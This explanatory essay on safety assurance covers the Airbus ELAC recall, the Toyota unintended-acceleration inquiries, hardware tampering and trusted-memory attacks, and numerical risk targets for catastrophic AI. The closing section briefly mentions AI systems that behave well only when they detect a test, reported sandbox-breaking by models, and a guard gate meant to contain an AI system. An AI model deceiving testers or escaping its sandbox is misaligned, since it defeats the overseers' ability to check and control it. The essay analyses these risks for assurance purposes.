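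On 28 November, Airbus sent airlines an urgent notice. Airbus' *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025) reports that one type of the computer, ELAC B, is vulnerable to solar flares when it runs software version L104. In the worst case, the elevators could move without a command and overstress the aircraft's structure. Airlines had to act before each affected aircraft's next flight, and European and US regulators made the instruction compulsory the same day. The recall covered around 6,000 aircraft, according to ch-aviation's *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s* (2025).

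Airlines went back to the previous software version, L103+. Airbus stated that earlier versions on the same hardware were not affected, so airlines could remove the vulnerability without anyone developing a new computer or program. Writing a corrected version can take months, as the Boeing case shows. Mechanics uploaded L103+ where the aircraft and its computers could accept new software, and otherwise exchanged both ELACs for units that already contained it. Airbus allowed three hours of labour for this. ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* (2025) reports that newer aircraft generally needed only the upload, while older ones needed the exchange.

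If Airbus is right, the fault model was the part of the assurance argument that failed. Particles strike the same chips at the same rate whichever program is running, but L104 evidently handled some effect of a strike less well than L103+ did. In the earlier formula, faults outside the model defeat the hardware assumption at a rate of (1 − c)λ, where λ is the rate of all faults and c is the fraction that the design survives. If a software update lowered c from 99.9% to 99%, the rate of dangerous faults would rise tenfold, but measurements of the chip would not change. Airbus has not said what L104 did differently, so it is unclear whether the software's requirements were wrong or the programmers made a mistake.

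Solar flares also undermine the assumption that λ is constant. Suppose the rate of strikes rises a hundredfold for one hour in every 10,000. The average rate goes up by only 1%, but the chance that strikes affect both ELACs in the same hour depends on the average of λ², which doubles. Hard inputs have a similar effect in Eckhardt and Lee's model of separately written programs, where they make the programs more likely to fail together.

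Most A320-family flights used other software, and the record with L104 is hard to interpret. If 6,000 aircraft had each flown 3,000 hours a year with L104 for five years, one upset would mean a rate of about 10⁻⁸ per hour, ten times the limit for a catastrophic failure. But this upset was mild, and its rate does not show how often the same fault would move the elevators far enough to damage the aircraft.

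The official conclusions are more cautious than Airbus's notice. The NTSB published a preliminary report on 29 January 2026, according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*. The NTSB's published account calls a concern with the ELAC's software design a "possible contributing factor", attributes that finding to Airbus and does not mention the Sun. In August 2026 the NTSB still listed the investigation as ongoing. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency order in July, also calls an ELAC malfunction only a possible contributing factor. It lets airlines install later versions of the computer as well as L103+, but still bans L104 on the affected aircraft. Airbus's notice says the investigation uncovered the vulnerability, but does not say that a solar flare caused the upset on Flight 1230.

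## The Toyota unintended-acceleration inquiries

Engineers investigating unintended acceleration in cars had much less data than the Qantas investigators, who could reconstruct the upset almost second by second from flight recorders. Between 2000 and 2010 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), received 9,698 complaints of unintended acceleration, 3,054 of them about Toyotas. NHTSA asked NASA's Engineering and Safety Center whether Toyota's electronics could be the cause. NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011) concentrates on the 2005 Camry, whose crash recorder stores nothing from before a crash.

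### The electronic throttle

In older cars a cable connects the accelerator pedal to the throttle, a valve that lets air into the engine. Toyota replaced the cable with electronics in the 2002 Camry. Two sensors measure the pedal's position. A main processor uses their signals to calculate a throttle angle and drives a motor that moves the valve. Two more sensors measure the valve's actual angle. A monitoring chip exchanges regular signals with the main processor and can cut power to the motor. If the chip does so, springs return the valve to a position slightly more open than idle.

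The monitoring chip does not repeat the main processor's calculations and compare the results, as the two microcontrollers on CLEARSY's railway board do. NASA describes several fail-safe modes:

- **Limp home:** if one pedal sensor fails, the other controls the throttle, but only up to about 15 degrees above idle.
- **Motor off:** if the throttle sensors disagree or either processor fails, the motor loses power.
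- **Fuel cut:** if either pedal sensor indicates that the driver has released the pedal, the engine cannot exceed 2,500 revolutions per minute, whatever the throttle is doing.
- **Engine off:** if the throttle sticks and then lets in too much air, the engine stops.

The fuel cut protects against many faults because it works regardless of what opened the throttle. But the main processor carries it out, so a fault there might both open the throttle and disable the fuel cut.

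### What NASA tested and found

NASA's engineers simulated broken wires and short circuits on bench models and on six cars bought from owners who had complained. They also exposed the cars to electromagnetic interference well above certification levels. Some engines slowed or stalled, but none accelerated.

They examined the software, more than 280,000 lines of code, using static analysers, which look for errors without running the program, and the model checker SPIN. They also built MATLAB models of the control algorithms and checked them against the bench hardware.

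Over half of the complaints reviewed described a large throttle opening of unknown cause. NASA set the threshold for a large opening at 25 degrees above idle, where a driver who pumps the brakes can lose power assistance. NASA found two hypothetical ways for the electronics to open the throttle that far without leaving a trouble code.

In the first, both pedal signals fail in a way that mimics a pressed pedal. The pedal from one car that was the subject of a complaint had its two signals partly shorted together by a tin whisker, a hair-like crystal that grows from tin plating. With some driver input, a fault like this could make the throttle jump to 15 degrees. Opening the throttle further required a second fault with a precise electrical resistance. NASA expected such faults to leave trouble codes in ordinary use, and warranty records did not show the pattern.

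In the second scenario, the main processor opens the throttle by itself but keeps controlling fuel and ignition, resets its watchdog timer and sends normal messages to the monitoring chip. NASA found no path through the code that would cause this.

NASA concluded that the electronics were not a likely cause of the large throttle openings, but that the absence of proof "does not vindicate the system", because no reasonable amount of testing or analysis can show that electronics and software this complex are free of errors. Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood went further, saying, according to Automotive Fleet, "There is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas." The U.S. Department of Transportation accepted two mechanical causes, sticking pedals and pedals that become trapped, for example under a floor mat.

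NASA could not observe signals inside the control unit's chips, and it excluded faults in timing margins from its study. Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a critic of the inquiry, complained that NHTSA had made it extremely difficult for outsiders to see how the two agencies reached their conclusions.

### Bookout v. Toyota

In 2013 an Oklahoma jury heard a case about a 2005 Camry crash that injured the driver, Jean Bookout, and killed her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. *Toyota Case* (Yoshida, 2013) describes it as the first of several hundred such cases in which a jury heard extensive testimony from specialists in embedded systems. The plaintiffs called Michael Barr, who had studied Toyota's source code with his team, and Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University, who had not seen the code and relied on Barr's reports, NASA's report and Toyota's design documents.

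The Camry's engine software runs as 24 tasks, and an operating system keeps a record in memory of which ones to run. One task, which Barr called Task X, sets the throttle angle and runs the cruise control. Barr's best-known claim was that changing one bit in the record can stop Task X while the rest of the program continues. He says in *Toyota Case* that either a particle strike or a software bug could change the bit, and that Toyota had left tens of millions of combinations of stopped tasks untested.

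Barr also argued that the protection against memory corruption was weak. EDN's *Toyota's killer firmware* reports that the software kept spare copies of many variables, but not of the operating system's record or the target throttle angle. Toyota had estimated that the program used 41% of its stack, the memory set aside for temporary data, but Barr put it at 94%. An overflowing stack overwrites neighbouring data, and the processor had no memory protection to prevent this.

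A watchdog timer restarts a processor that stops sending it a regular signal. This works when the whole program hangs, but if one task stops and another keeps sending the signal, the timer never runs out. Barr testified that, for this reason, Toyota's watchdog could not detect the loss of an individual task.

Koopman objected mainly to the architecture. In the District Court of Oklahoma County's *Transcript of Afternoon Trial Proceedings* (2013), he argues that a safe design needs two computers that each read their own inputs and check each other, so that a fault in one cannot corrupt the other. Toyota's two chips shared the converter that turned sensor voltages into numbers, and the fail-safes ran on the same processors as the calculations they were checking.

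Koopman also criticized the quality of the code. Barr had counted 81,514 violations of MISRA-C, a set of rules for writing safe programs in C. A paper by a Toyota engineer had suggested one major bug for every 30 violations, which gives 2,717 major bugs. Koopman did not claim that this count was exact, and even an exact count would not give a failure rate or show how many of the bugs affect the throttle.

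The same testimony includes Toyota's replies. The company told one customer that the brakes and throttle would have to fail at exactly the same time, which was "virtually impossible", because the brakes always override the throttle. NASA found, however, that slowing a 2005 Camry at 0.25 g can take 112 pounds of force on the pedal if the driver has pumped the brakes with the throttle open 35 degrees. The brakes can still work, but a frightened driver may not press hard enough. A Toyota technician who investigated complaints ruled out software because the system had fail-safes. According to the plaintiffs' lawyer, Toyota also argued that it had examined the car and could not reproduce the fault.

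The jury found against Toyota on 24 October 2013, and the parties then settled. Safety Research & Strategies (2013) reports a plaintiffs' lawyer's impression that the jurors had been ready to punish the company. To reach their verdict, the jurors only had to find the plaintiffs' account more likely than not.

### Tests, source code and crashes

| Claim | Evidence | Link to real events |
|---|---|---|
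| A sticking or trapped pedal can hold the throttle open | Government investigation | The regulator accepted both as causes |
| A tin whisker can short the two pedal signals | NASA found one and tested the pedal on a car | It came from a complaint car, but NASA never found the second fault that a large opening requires |
| Stopping Task X can cause unintended acceleration | Barr's team flipped bits in a modified system | None shown |
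| The stack can overflow and corrupt memory | Barr inferred it from the source code | None shown |
| The main processor can fail without the monitoring chip noticing | Koopman inferred it from the design | None shown |

Koopman (2014) notes that the Bookout car left 150 feet of skid marks, which the plaintiffs took to mean that the throttle was open while the driver braked. Skid marks are good evidence of hard braking but not of why the throttle was open. Even Barr's theory of the accident needed more than one flipped bit, since another safeguard, the brake echo check, also had to fail. One engineer in the discussion *Automobile Safety-Critical Kit (Bookout v. Toyota Motor transcript)* thought Barr had shown that the code was unsatisfactory but was not convinced that it had anything to do with the crash.

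The two inquiries also reached different conclusions about the hardware. NASA wrote that the memory had error correction, but according to another message in the same discussion, Barr testified that the 2005 Camry's control board had none.

### Fleet hours and rare faults

Koopman compared Toyota's testing with the driving its customers do. If 400,000 Camrys from one model year each run for an hour a day, they accumulate

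400,000 × 365 ≈ 1.46 × 10⁸ hours a year

He generously credited Toyota with 12 million hours of testing. A fault that occurs once in 20 million hours would have a 55% chance of never appearing in those tests, but would occur about seven times a year in the fleet.

Estimating the number of dangerous bit flips also requires a fault rate. The memory of the invented car microcontroller described earlier has a raw rate of 200 FIT, which error correction reduces to 1 FIT. Only some flips would both open the throttle and escape the fail-safes. Koopman gave the example of built-in tests that catch 19 faults out of 20, in which case at most 5% of flips would be dangerous.

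| Share of flips that are dangerous | Events a year without error correction | Events a year with error correction |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.5 | 0.007 |
| 1% | 0.3 | 0.0015 |
| 0.001% | 0.0003 | 0.0000015 |

The top left figure corresponds to 10 FIT, the limit that ISO 26262 sets for its most critical systems. A test of a few cars has almost no chance of revealing such a rate. At that rate, NASA could have expected one event in about 1,900 years of running its six cars day and night. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 10 FIT would take those cars about 5,700 years without an event. Koopman pointed out that engineers can't shorten the test by flipping the bit themselves unless they modify the car.

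The fleet drives enough hours, but complaints are a poor record of the failures in that time. NASA estimated that owners report unintended acceleration about once a year for every 100,000 vehicles, or four times a year for 400,000. Even if electronics caused every event and owners reported them all, the rate would be only about 27 FIT. Complaints are evidence against a rate of hundreds of FIT, provided that most owners report what happened. But they are not a reliable way to detect 1.5 electronic events a year among four complaints with mixed causes, especially since NASA found that complaints rose with publicity.

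Individual complaints also do little to identify the cause. The typical driver described an event that lasted seconds or minutes, left no trouble code and never happened again. NASA noted that either an intermittent electronic fault or a driver pressing the wrong pedal would fit this description.

In the bottom row of the table, only ten bits in a million are dangerous, and particle strikes would cause about one event in this fleet every 3,400 years, even without error correction. The bit-flip theory can explain a substantial number of complaints only if far more bits are dangerous or if a software bug, which the table does not include, corrupts them more often.

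### The disputed AND gate

NASA's second scenario requires the main processor to open the throttle while still controlling the fuel, answering the watchdog and sending normal messages. It looks improbable because all four conditions must hold at once, and a fault tree would join them at an AND gate. But the last three only require the processor to keep working normally, so a single event could satisfy several of the four if Task X stopped and the other tasks carried on. Koopman told the jury that AND gates help only if their inputs are independent.

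His argument shows that a single point of failure is possible in the design, but not how often it would cause an accident. That depends on whether the monitoring chip would have cut the motor's power in time. Koopman believed that NASA had never received that chip's software, according to the District Court of Oklahoma County's *Transcript of Morning Trial Proceedings* (2013).

Because there was no agreed fault model, NASA could not rule out an electronic cause, and the plaintiffs could not show how likely one was. Anyone writing an assurance argument before the car went on sale would have had to specify whether the memory had error correction, which variables had backup copies and which faults the monitoring chip could detect. The argument's central claim might have been that, after any single corruption of the main processor's memory, the monitoring chip closes the throttle within a stated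 time if the driver is not pressing the accelerator.

Engineers could have tested that claim by flipping random bits in a control unit on a bench while simulating different driving conditions. If 3,000 flips produced no dangerous result, they could be 95% confident that fewer than one flip in 1,000 is dangerous under those conditions. Even without error correction, that would mean at most 0.2 FIT, or about 0.03 events a year in the fleet. At a minute per flip, the test would take about 50 hours. It would not cover stack overflows or other software bugs, which would need a separate argument.

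## Why tampering has no failure rate

Engineers can measure how often particles flip bits, although the two sides in the Toyota cases disagreed about how often a flipped bit would open the throttle. Nobody can measure a rate for tampering in the same way, because a person decides whether to tamper, when, and which chip to alter.

Someone who flips bits deliberately will aim for the few that do harm when flipped, so it makes no sense to multiply a fault rate by the share of faults that do harm, as engineers do for particle strikes.

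Multiplying failure probabilities across redundant parts fails for a similar reason. Five flight processors that each break with probability 10⁻³ lose their majority with a probability of about 10⁻⁸, because three must break independently. An attacker who finds a way to alter one of five identical processors can probably alter the other four in the same way. Tampering is then a common-cause failure, with a β close to 100%.

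### Attempt, success and detection

An assessor can still split the tampering term into three factors:

P(tampering does harm) = P(attempt) × P(it works | attempt) × P(inspection misses it | it works)

The second factor means little unless it specifies the attacker's budget, because someone who spends enough can break into almost any chip. A usable claim might be that an attacker with €10,000 and one night in the server room succeeds one time in ten. The owner can test that claim by hiring people to try with that budget and time and counting how often they succeed, but no such trial exists for the first factor.

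The factors also depend on one another, since people mostly attack when they expect to succeed. Suppose an assessor is 95% sure that only amateurs are interested, who would try with probability 10% and succeed one time in 1,000. The assessor gives a 5% chance that a government agency is interested, which would try with probability 50% and succeed half the time. The overall probability of a successful attack is about 1.3%. Multiplying the average chance of an attempt (12%) by the average chance of success (2.6%) gives only 0.3%.

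Attackers also react to defences. If three ways into a system work with probability 50%, 20% and 1%, and engineers reduce the first to 1%, an attacker who chooses at random has a 7% chance of success instead of 24%. An attacker who knows the system would switch to the second way in and still have a 20% chance, down from 50%.

### Altered chips

A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuits. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) explain in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* that most companies that design chips no longer own a factory, so they send the finished layout to a foundry. An employee there, or someone who intercepts the file, could insert a trojan, and nobody can patch the chip afterwards. A proof that covers the design down to its logic gates does not prevent this, because the foundry can build the wrong gates from a correct design.

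Ordinary tests seldom expose a trojan that waits for a rare trigger. Engineers can also compare a chip's power consumption and other signals with those of a chip they know to be good. According to *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015), this usually fails once the trojan is more than 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than the rest of the chip. On a chip with a billion transistors, a trojan with fewer than about 100,000 transistors would usually go undetected. Designers can add circuits that detect changes, but whoever alters the chip can alter those circuits too.

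Inspectors can also look at the chip itself. Detailed imaging usually destroys the chip by grinding or etching it away. Nondestructive methods either need a particle accelerator as a light source or show less detail. Inspectors therefore examine a sample and draw conclusions about the rest.

### How many chips to inspect

Suppose an attacker has altered a fraction f of a large batch, and inspection never misses an alteration. The chance that n random samples include at least one altered chip is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ, so 95% confidence takes

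n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − f)

| Altered chips | Samples for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1% of a large batch | 299 |
| 0.1% of a large batch | 2,995 |
| One chip among N | 95% of N |

The last row follows from a simpler rule, that a sample of n chips contains the one altered chip with probability n/N.

These figures hold for any f, but the attacker chooses f. An attacker who knows that the buyer will inspect 299 chips can alter one chip in 10,000 and face only a 3% chance of discovery. An attacker at the foundry has less choice, because a change to the layout file or to the masks (the templates that print the circuit) affects every chip made from them. One perfect inspection would be enough to detect the change. Sampling is weakest against someone who swaps a single chip on its way to the customer.

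Buying spare chips protects against a single altered chip better than inspecting the spares does. If a buyer needs ten chips, orders 1,000 and picks ten at random, the altered chip has a 1% chance of ending up in the machine. Cutting open the other 990 would not lower that chance, because the ten in the machine would still be uninspected. Random selection protects the buyer only if the attacker cannot reach the chips afterward.

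### What inspectors found in a blind test

Real inspections miss some alterations. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* describes a test on chips from four manufacturing generations, with features from 90 to 28 nanometres. The researchers could not alter finished chips, so Thorben Moos, who had designed them, made 40 small changes to the design files instead. His colleagues, who did not know what the changes were or where to look, photographed the lowest layers of the chips with an electron microscope and used an algorithm to search for differences.

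They found 37 of the 40 changes and raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million standard cells, the small ready-made logic blocks that designers use to build a chip. All three misses were on the 28-nanometre chip.

Dorschel and colleagues later applied a new comparison method to the same images. The table covers the 24 changes in which one cell had replaced another.

| Generation | Changes planted | Found in the blind test | False alarms | Found by the 2026 method | False alarms |
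|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 | 6 | 136 | 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | Over 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 | 6 | 11 | 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 6 | 3 | 343 | 6 | 91 |

The new method missed nothing, but this second test was not blind, because Moos took part. Even a blind score of 24 out of 24 would show only that the method misses fewer than about 12% of such changes, with 95% confidence.

A bigger limitation is that Moos's team picked the replacement cells at random, which an attacker would not do. Dorschel and colleagues therefore searched for the swaps an expert would choose. In all four generations they found cells that do different jobs but look almost or exactly alike in the images. At 28 nanometres, five pairs were identical by their measure, and their method mostly failed to tell them apart. They also designed, but did not manufacture, a version of the Ibex processor in which a few such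 swaps disabled the check that controls which programs may use privileged functions.

Better microscopes alone would not solve this, because the cells look alike. Designers can avoid these cells with little effect on the chip. Leaving the nine cell types out of a 28-nanometre design increased its area by 0.013% and its delay by 0.047%. An attacker could still put one of those cells into the chip, but it would no longer resemble the cell it replaced.

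If inspectors overlook half of the altered chips they examine, they need 598 samples instead of 299 to find tampering that affects 1% of a batch. If they cannot detect the change at all, no number of samples will reveal it.

The attacker in this study can only exchange cells from the standard set. A foundry could also change the impurities that give silicon its electrical properties, and ordinary images would not show the change. Dorschel and colleagues accept that no practical defence exists against an attacker with unlimited control over manufacturing. They also expect the problem to get worse as features shrink, and the features on today's data-centre chips are already far smaller than 28 nanometres.

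### Attacks on protected memory

An attacker can also tamper with a working machine. Many server processors can run selected programs in a trusted execution environment, which encrypts their memory so that even the company running the server cannot read it. In 2025 researchers published three attacks on these environments, WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. Each uses a small device placed between the memory modules and the rest of the machine.

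The Battering RAM device costs less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, whose researchers worked on the attack. TEE.fail was the first of the three attacks to work against DDR5, the newer type of server memory. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research, but it also reported that keys stolen with the attack can undermine Nvidia's protections for AI workloads on graphics processors.

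Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same position and announces no mitigation. However, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists fixes for another attack that needs physical access and falls outside the company's threat model. The 2025 attacks would be harder to fix. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces Battering RAM and TEE.fail to the way the processor encrypts memory, which only new hardware can change. It also notes that guarded data centres resist these attacks better because someone has to install the device.

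Treating such a device as "out of scope" is a hardware assumption like those on seL4's list, which also requires that nobody has tampered with the machine. AMD and Intel protect the data only if nobody attaches one, and the assurance argument for a particular data centre has to supply the evidence for that, from locks, guards and staff vetting. This works when the attacker is an outsider, but not when the customer is worried about the company that runs the data centre, which these products are also meant to protect against.

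### Cost or probability

Security engineers often prefer to describe how much an attack would cost. The US National Security Agency (NSA) does this for custom chips in military systems. Its *DoD Microelectronics* (2022) sorts systems into three levels of assurance by the harm that failure or subversion would cause, up to an existential risk to the US government. It then ranks threats by their cost and usefulness to the adversary.

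An attack's cost depends on access, which ranges from a single available entry point to several difficult ones; technology, which ranges from existing public methods to anything technically feasible; and investment, which ranges from minimal resources to a national priority. Its usefulness depends on what it achieves and how precisely the attacker can aim it. NSA's *DoD Microelectronics* (2024) assigns the most likely threats, those that are low-cost and rewarding, to the lowest level, and NSA's *DoD Microelectronics* (2023) adds feasible but high-cost threats at the highest level. NSA treats cost and usefulness as measures of likelihood, but it uses them to rank threats without assigning probabilities.

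Nuclear regulators have also declined to put a number on the risk of sabotage. When a citizens' group challenged the licence of the Limerick nuclear plant, the Third Circuit (1989), a US appeals court, allowed the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to leave sabotage out of its environmental assessment. As Environmental Law Reporter's *Limerick Ecology Action v. NRC* summarises the ruling, the NRC had reasonably concluded that the risk assessment techniques of the time gave no meaningful basis for measuring that risk. The court did send the case back over severe accidents, because the NRC had not properly considered design changes to limit them. NRC staff have since confirmed that the agency's reactor safety goals cover accidents but not sabotage.

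Risk analysts who use subjective probabilities object that leaving tampering out of the sum has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero. They argue that anyone who decides how many guards to hire already assumes some likelihood of attack, and that stating it as a probability lets others challenge it. Security engineers reply that nobody can check the number against experience, and that it looks like a measured failure rate once it is in the sum.

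Suppose tampering may cause failure with probability at most 10⁻⁶ a year, and an assessor is 99% sure that nobody will try in a given year. At most one attempt in 10,000 may then succeed unnoticed. To show that by trial, the owner would need about 30,000 failed attempts by hired attackers as skilled as the real ones. The calculation is useful for showing that the owner could not collect enough evidence to confirm that the target is met, but it would be much less useful for reporting that the target had been met.

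A cost claim is easier to test, because one successful attack that costs less than claimed refutes it. But it can go out of date quickly. An assessor who assumed that only a well-funded laboratory could read protected memory would have had to revise that assumption in 2025. A cost claim also can't be a term in the bound P(A fails) + P(V fails), which adds probabilities. One solution is to make the bound conditional, for example "if nobody spends more than €1 million on an attack, the probability of failure is at most 10⁻⁶". The people who accept the system then have to judge whether anyone would spend more.

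### What proofs and redundancy contribute

| Tampering | Contribution of a proof | Contribution of redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| Someone changes the design before manufacture | Repeating the proof on the final gate-level design can expose a change in behaviour | None with identical chips, some with separate designs |
| The foundry changes the chip | None directly, though it gives inspectors a trustworthy design for comparison | Some, if most of the chips come from other foundries |
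| Someone swaps one chip in transit | None | The other chips outvote it |
| Someone flips bits in memory | Full protection if the fault model allows those flips | The other copies outvote the damaged one, unless the attacker reaches a majority |
| Someone reads protected memory | None if the model leaves out physical access | None, and every extra copy is another place to read the secret |

Unlike fault statistics, a proof can cover tampering as well as random faults. NASA's theorem about voting computers holds whatever a faulty processor does, so it also holds for a processor that an attacker controls. BFAVerifier's theorems cover every bit flip in any one weight, including the most damaging one. But an attacker changes the chance that a theorem's assumptions hold, such as the assumption that a majority of the processors are sound.

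Buying from different suppliers makes that assumption harder to defeat, but it helps much less than redundancy does against random faults, because the probabilities of random failures multiply while an attacker's costs only add up. If compromising one supplier costs a million euros, compromising three of five costs about three million, and probably less, since the attacker learns from the first.

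Three brands of chip may also share a foundry, or the software that turns a design into a layout. NSA released a threat catalogue for custom chips in August 2026, according to the chip company Rambus. Intelligence Community News' *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development* reports that the catalogue's 18 categories include design software and design blocks bought from third parties. Suppliers that look separate may use the same software or blocks, so a single change to either could affect all of their chips.

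Diversity can make matters worse if one compromised channel is enough to do harm. If five suppliers each handle a secret, an attacker can steal it from any of them.

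## Whether a numerical hardware budget could be justified for catastrophic AI risk

Regulators and standards bodies could set hardware budgets for aircraft and cars because they had first chosen an acceptable rate of harm. Nobody has agreed on such a rate for advanced AI, where the harm could be millions of deaths or a permanent loss of human control. If there were an agreed rate, the residual hardware budget would be the share of it allowed for hardware failures.

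### Proposals for guarantees and limits

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers of powerful AI systems provide a quantitative safety guarantee with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and should reflect a level of risk that society has chosen, ideally by collective deliberation. A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification within the world model, or a limit on the probability that it fails to.

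They argue that testing cannot replace such a guarantee, because testers can miss serious failures and a deceptive system could behave well only when it detects a test. They cite bridge building as a precedent. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later cut the collapse rate to below 0.4% per decade.

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose "provably compliant hardware", including graphics processors that refuse to run any program without a proof that it meets a specification. They note that proofs are easy to check on "inexpensive, extremely reliable hardware". That is reasonable for the checking, since anyone can repeat it on three different kinds of chip. If one chip in 1,000 is defective and the defects are independent, all three are defective with probability 10⁻⁹. But a processor that must refuse a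 dangerous program has to work the first time, and its owner may have altered it. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken formally verified systems through the physical properties of their hardware. They propose physics-based proofs about simple components, with a protocol that reveals failure or tampering.

Risk thresholds set how large a probability of harm is tolerable. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, consider them more principled than capability thresholds, which limit what a model can do, but harder to evaluate reliably. They therefore recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) gives a partly numerical example of at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

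Tegmark has also asked companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that people lose control of a superintelligent system, according to *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*.

### What developers publish

Developers mostly describe catastrophic AI risk in words. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores OpenAI's framework 0% on expressing its risk tolerance fully in numbers. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but attaches no probability to it.

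*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that many organisations rely on marginal risk, the increase in risk over a chosen baseline. If the baseline is the previous model, ten successive releases could each add an acceptable 0.1% and together add about 1%.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also uses verbal ratings for misalignment, meaning that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. It rates severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed as "very unlikely", and catastrophic harm from such misalignment as "somewhat likely to be mitigated". If "very unlikely" means 1% and "somewhat likely" means 60%, the probability that such misalignment exists and its harm is not mitigated is 0.4%. If they mean 5% and 55%, it is 2.25%.

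The same report rates the overall risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from Anthropic's previous rating of "very low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, keeps the rating at "low". Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the assessment of Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November, also keeps it at "low".

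In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively agrees with the rating but says Anthropic's risk assessments still come down to "vibes". He objects that Anthropic collects a lot of data and then makes a judgement without saying in advance which result would change it.

### Two ways to derive a target

A regulator could scale a target from aviation by allowing AI the same expected number of deaths. Suppose an airliner carries 150 people and flies without stopping, 8,760 hours a year. At 10⁻⁹ per hour, one catastrophic failure condition then causes

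10⁻⁹ × 8,760 × 150 ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻³ expected deaths a year

An AI catastrophe that killed a million people would have to be a million times rarer than an accident that killed one person, which gives a limit of about 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ a year.

But the regulator could also start from all the world's aircraft. Suppose 10,000 are in the air at any time, and each has the 100 failure conditions that the British authorities assumed. Expected deaths then rise by a factor of a million, to about 1,300 a year, and the limit rises by the same factor. The choice of starting point is the weak step, because aviation's rules don't determine whether one AI system corresponds to one aircraft or to all of them.

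Aviation could also start from a known accident rate, which AI lacks. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) points out that some uses of AI have no social consensus on an acceptable failure rate and no accident record from which to derive one.

Nuclear safety goals have the same problem with scale. The LessWrong compilation *upper bounds on tolerable uncertainty and risk* lists national limits on the frequency of a large radioactive release, from 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year in the United States and Japan to 10⁻⁷ in France and Russia. Applying a limit of 10⁻⁶ a year to AI would treat the end of humanity as no worse than a release from one reactor. If such a release eventually killed 1,000 people, allowing the same expected number of deaths from an AI catastrophe that killed a million would require a limit of 10⁻⁹ a year.

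The other method derives the budget from the risk to the people exposed. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) distinguishes individual risk, one person's annual probability of death, from societal risk, the probability of an event with many deaths. UK nuclear regulation treats an individual risk below 10⁻⁶ a year as broadly acceptable. If an AI catastrophe would kill everyone, its annual probability equals each person's risk of dying from it, so the limit on that probability is also 10⁻⁶ a year.

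If a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, an annual probability of 10⁻⁶ means 8,000 expected deaths a year. A regulator who allowed only one expected death a year would need a probability of at most 1/(8 × 10⁹), or about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) does the same calculation for the Large Hadron Collider, which some critics feared could destroy the Earth. With 6.5 billion people and a limit of 1,000 expected deaths, the probability of disaster had to be below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷.

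| Starting point | Yearly limit if a million people die | Yearly limit if everyone dies |
|---|---|---|
| One aircraft, one failure condition | 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.6 × 10⁻¹³ |
| All aircraft, all failure conditions | 1.3 × 10⁻³ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Risk of 10⁻⁶ for each person | 8 × 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ |
| One expected death worldwide | 10⁻⁶ | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The third row shows the weak step in counting people. That row would allow a 0.8% chance every year of a million deaths, because each individual would probably not be among the victims. The fourth row avoids this, but its figure of one death is arbitrary. Neither row includes the future generations that would be lost if everyone died, which Ord and colleagues suggest may be the greatest loss. The limits for an event that kills everyone differ by a factor of about six million, so the arithmetic alone cannot justify any of them.

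### A ledger for one safeguard

An assessor can still add up the risks of a particular safeguard without an agreed target, and a simple safeguard is easier to assess than the AI system it protects against. In *Assurance of AI Systems from a Dependability Perspective* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby consider it infeasible to understand the behaviour of machine-learning components well enough for critical use. They recommend trusting those components as little as possible and surrounding them with simpler guards, some of them conventionally engineered and highly assured. They acknowledge that many guards need machine learning themselves to perceive their surroundings.

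The guard in this example is a gate between an AI system and the outside network. It passes a message only if the message carries a valid signature from an authorised person, so it doesn't need to perceive anything. Its program has a machine-checked proof and runs on five voting processors, separate from the AI system's computers. Staff test the gate every month. The ledger gives the estimated probability that the gate passes an unsigned message at the one moment in a year when this would lead to catastrophe.

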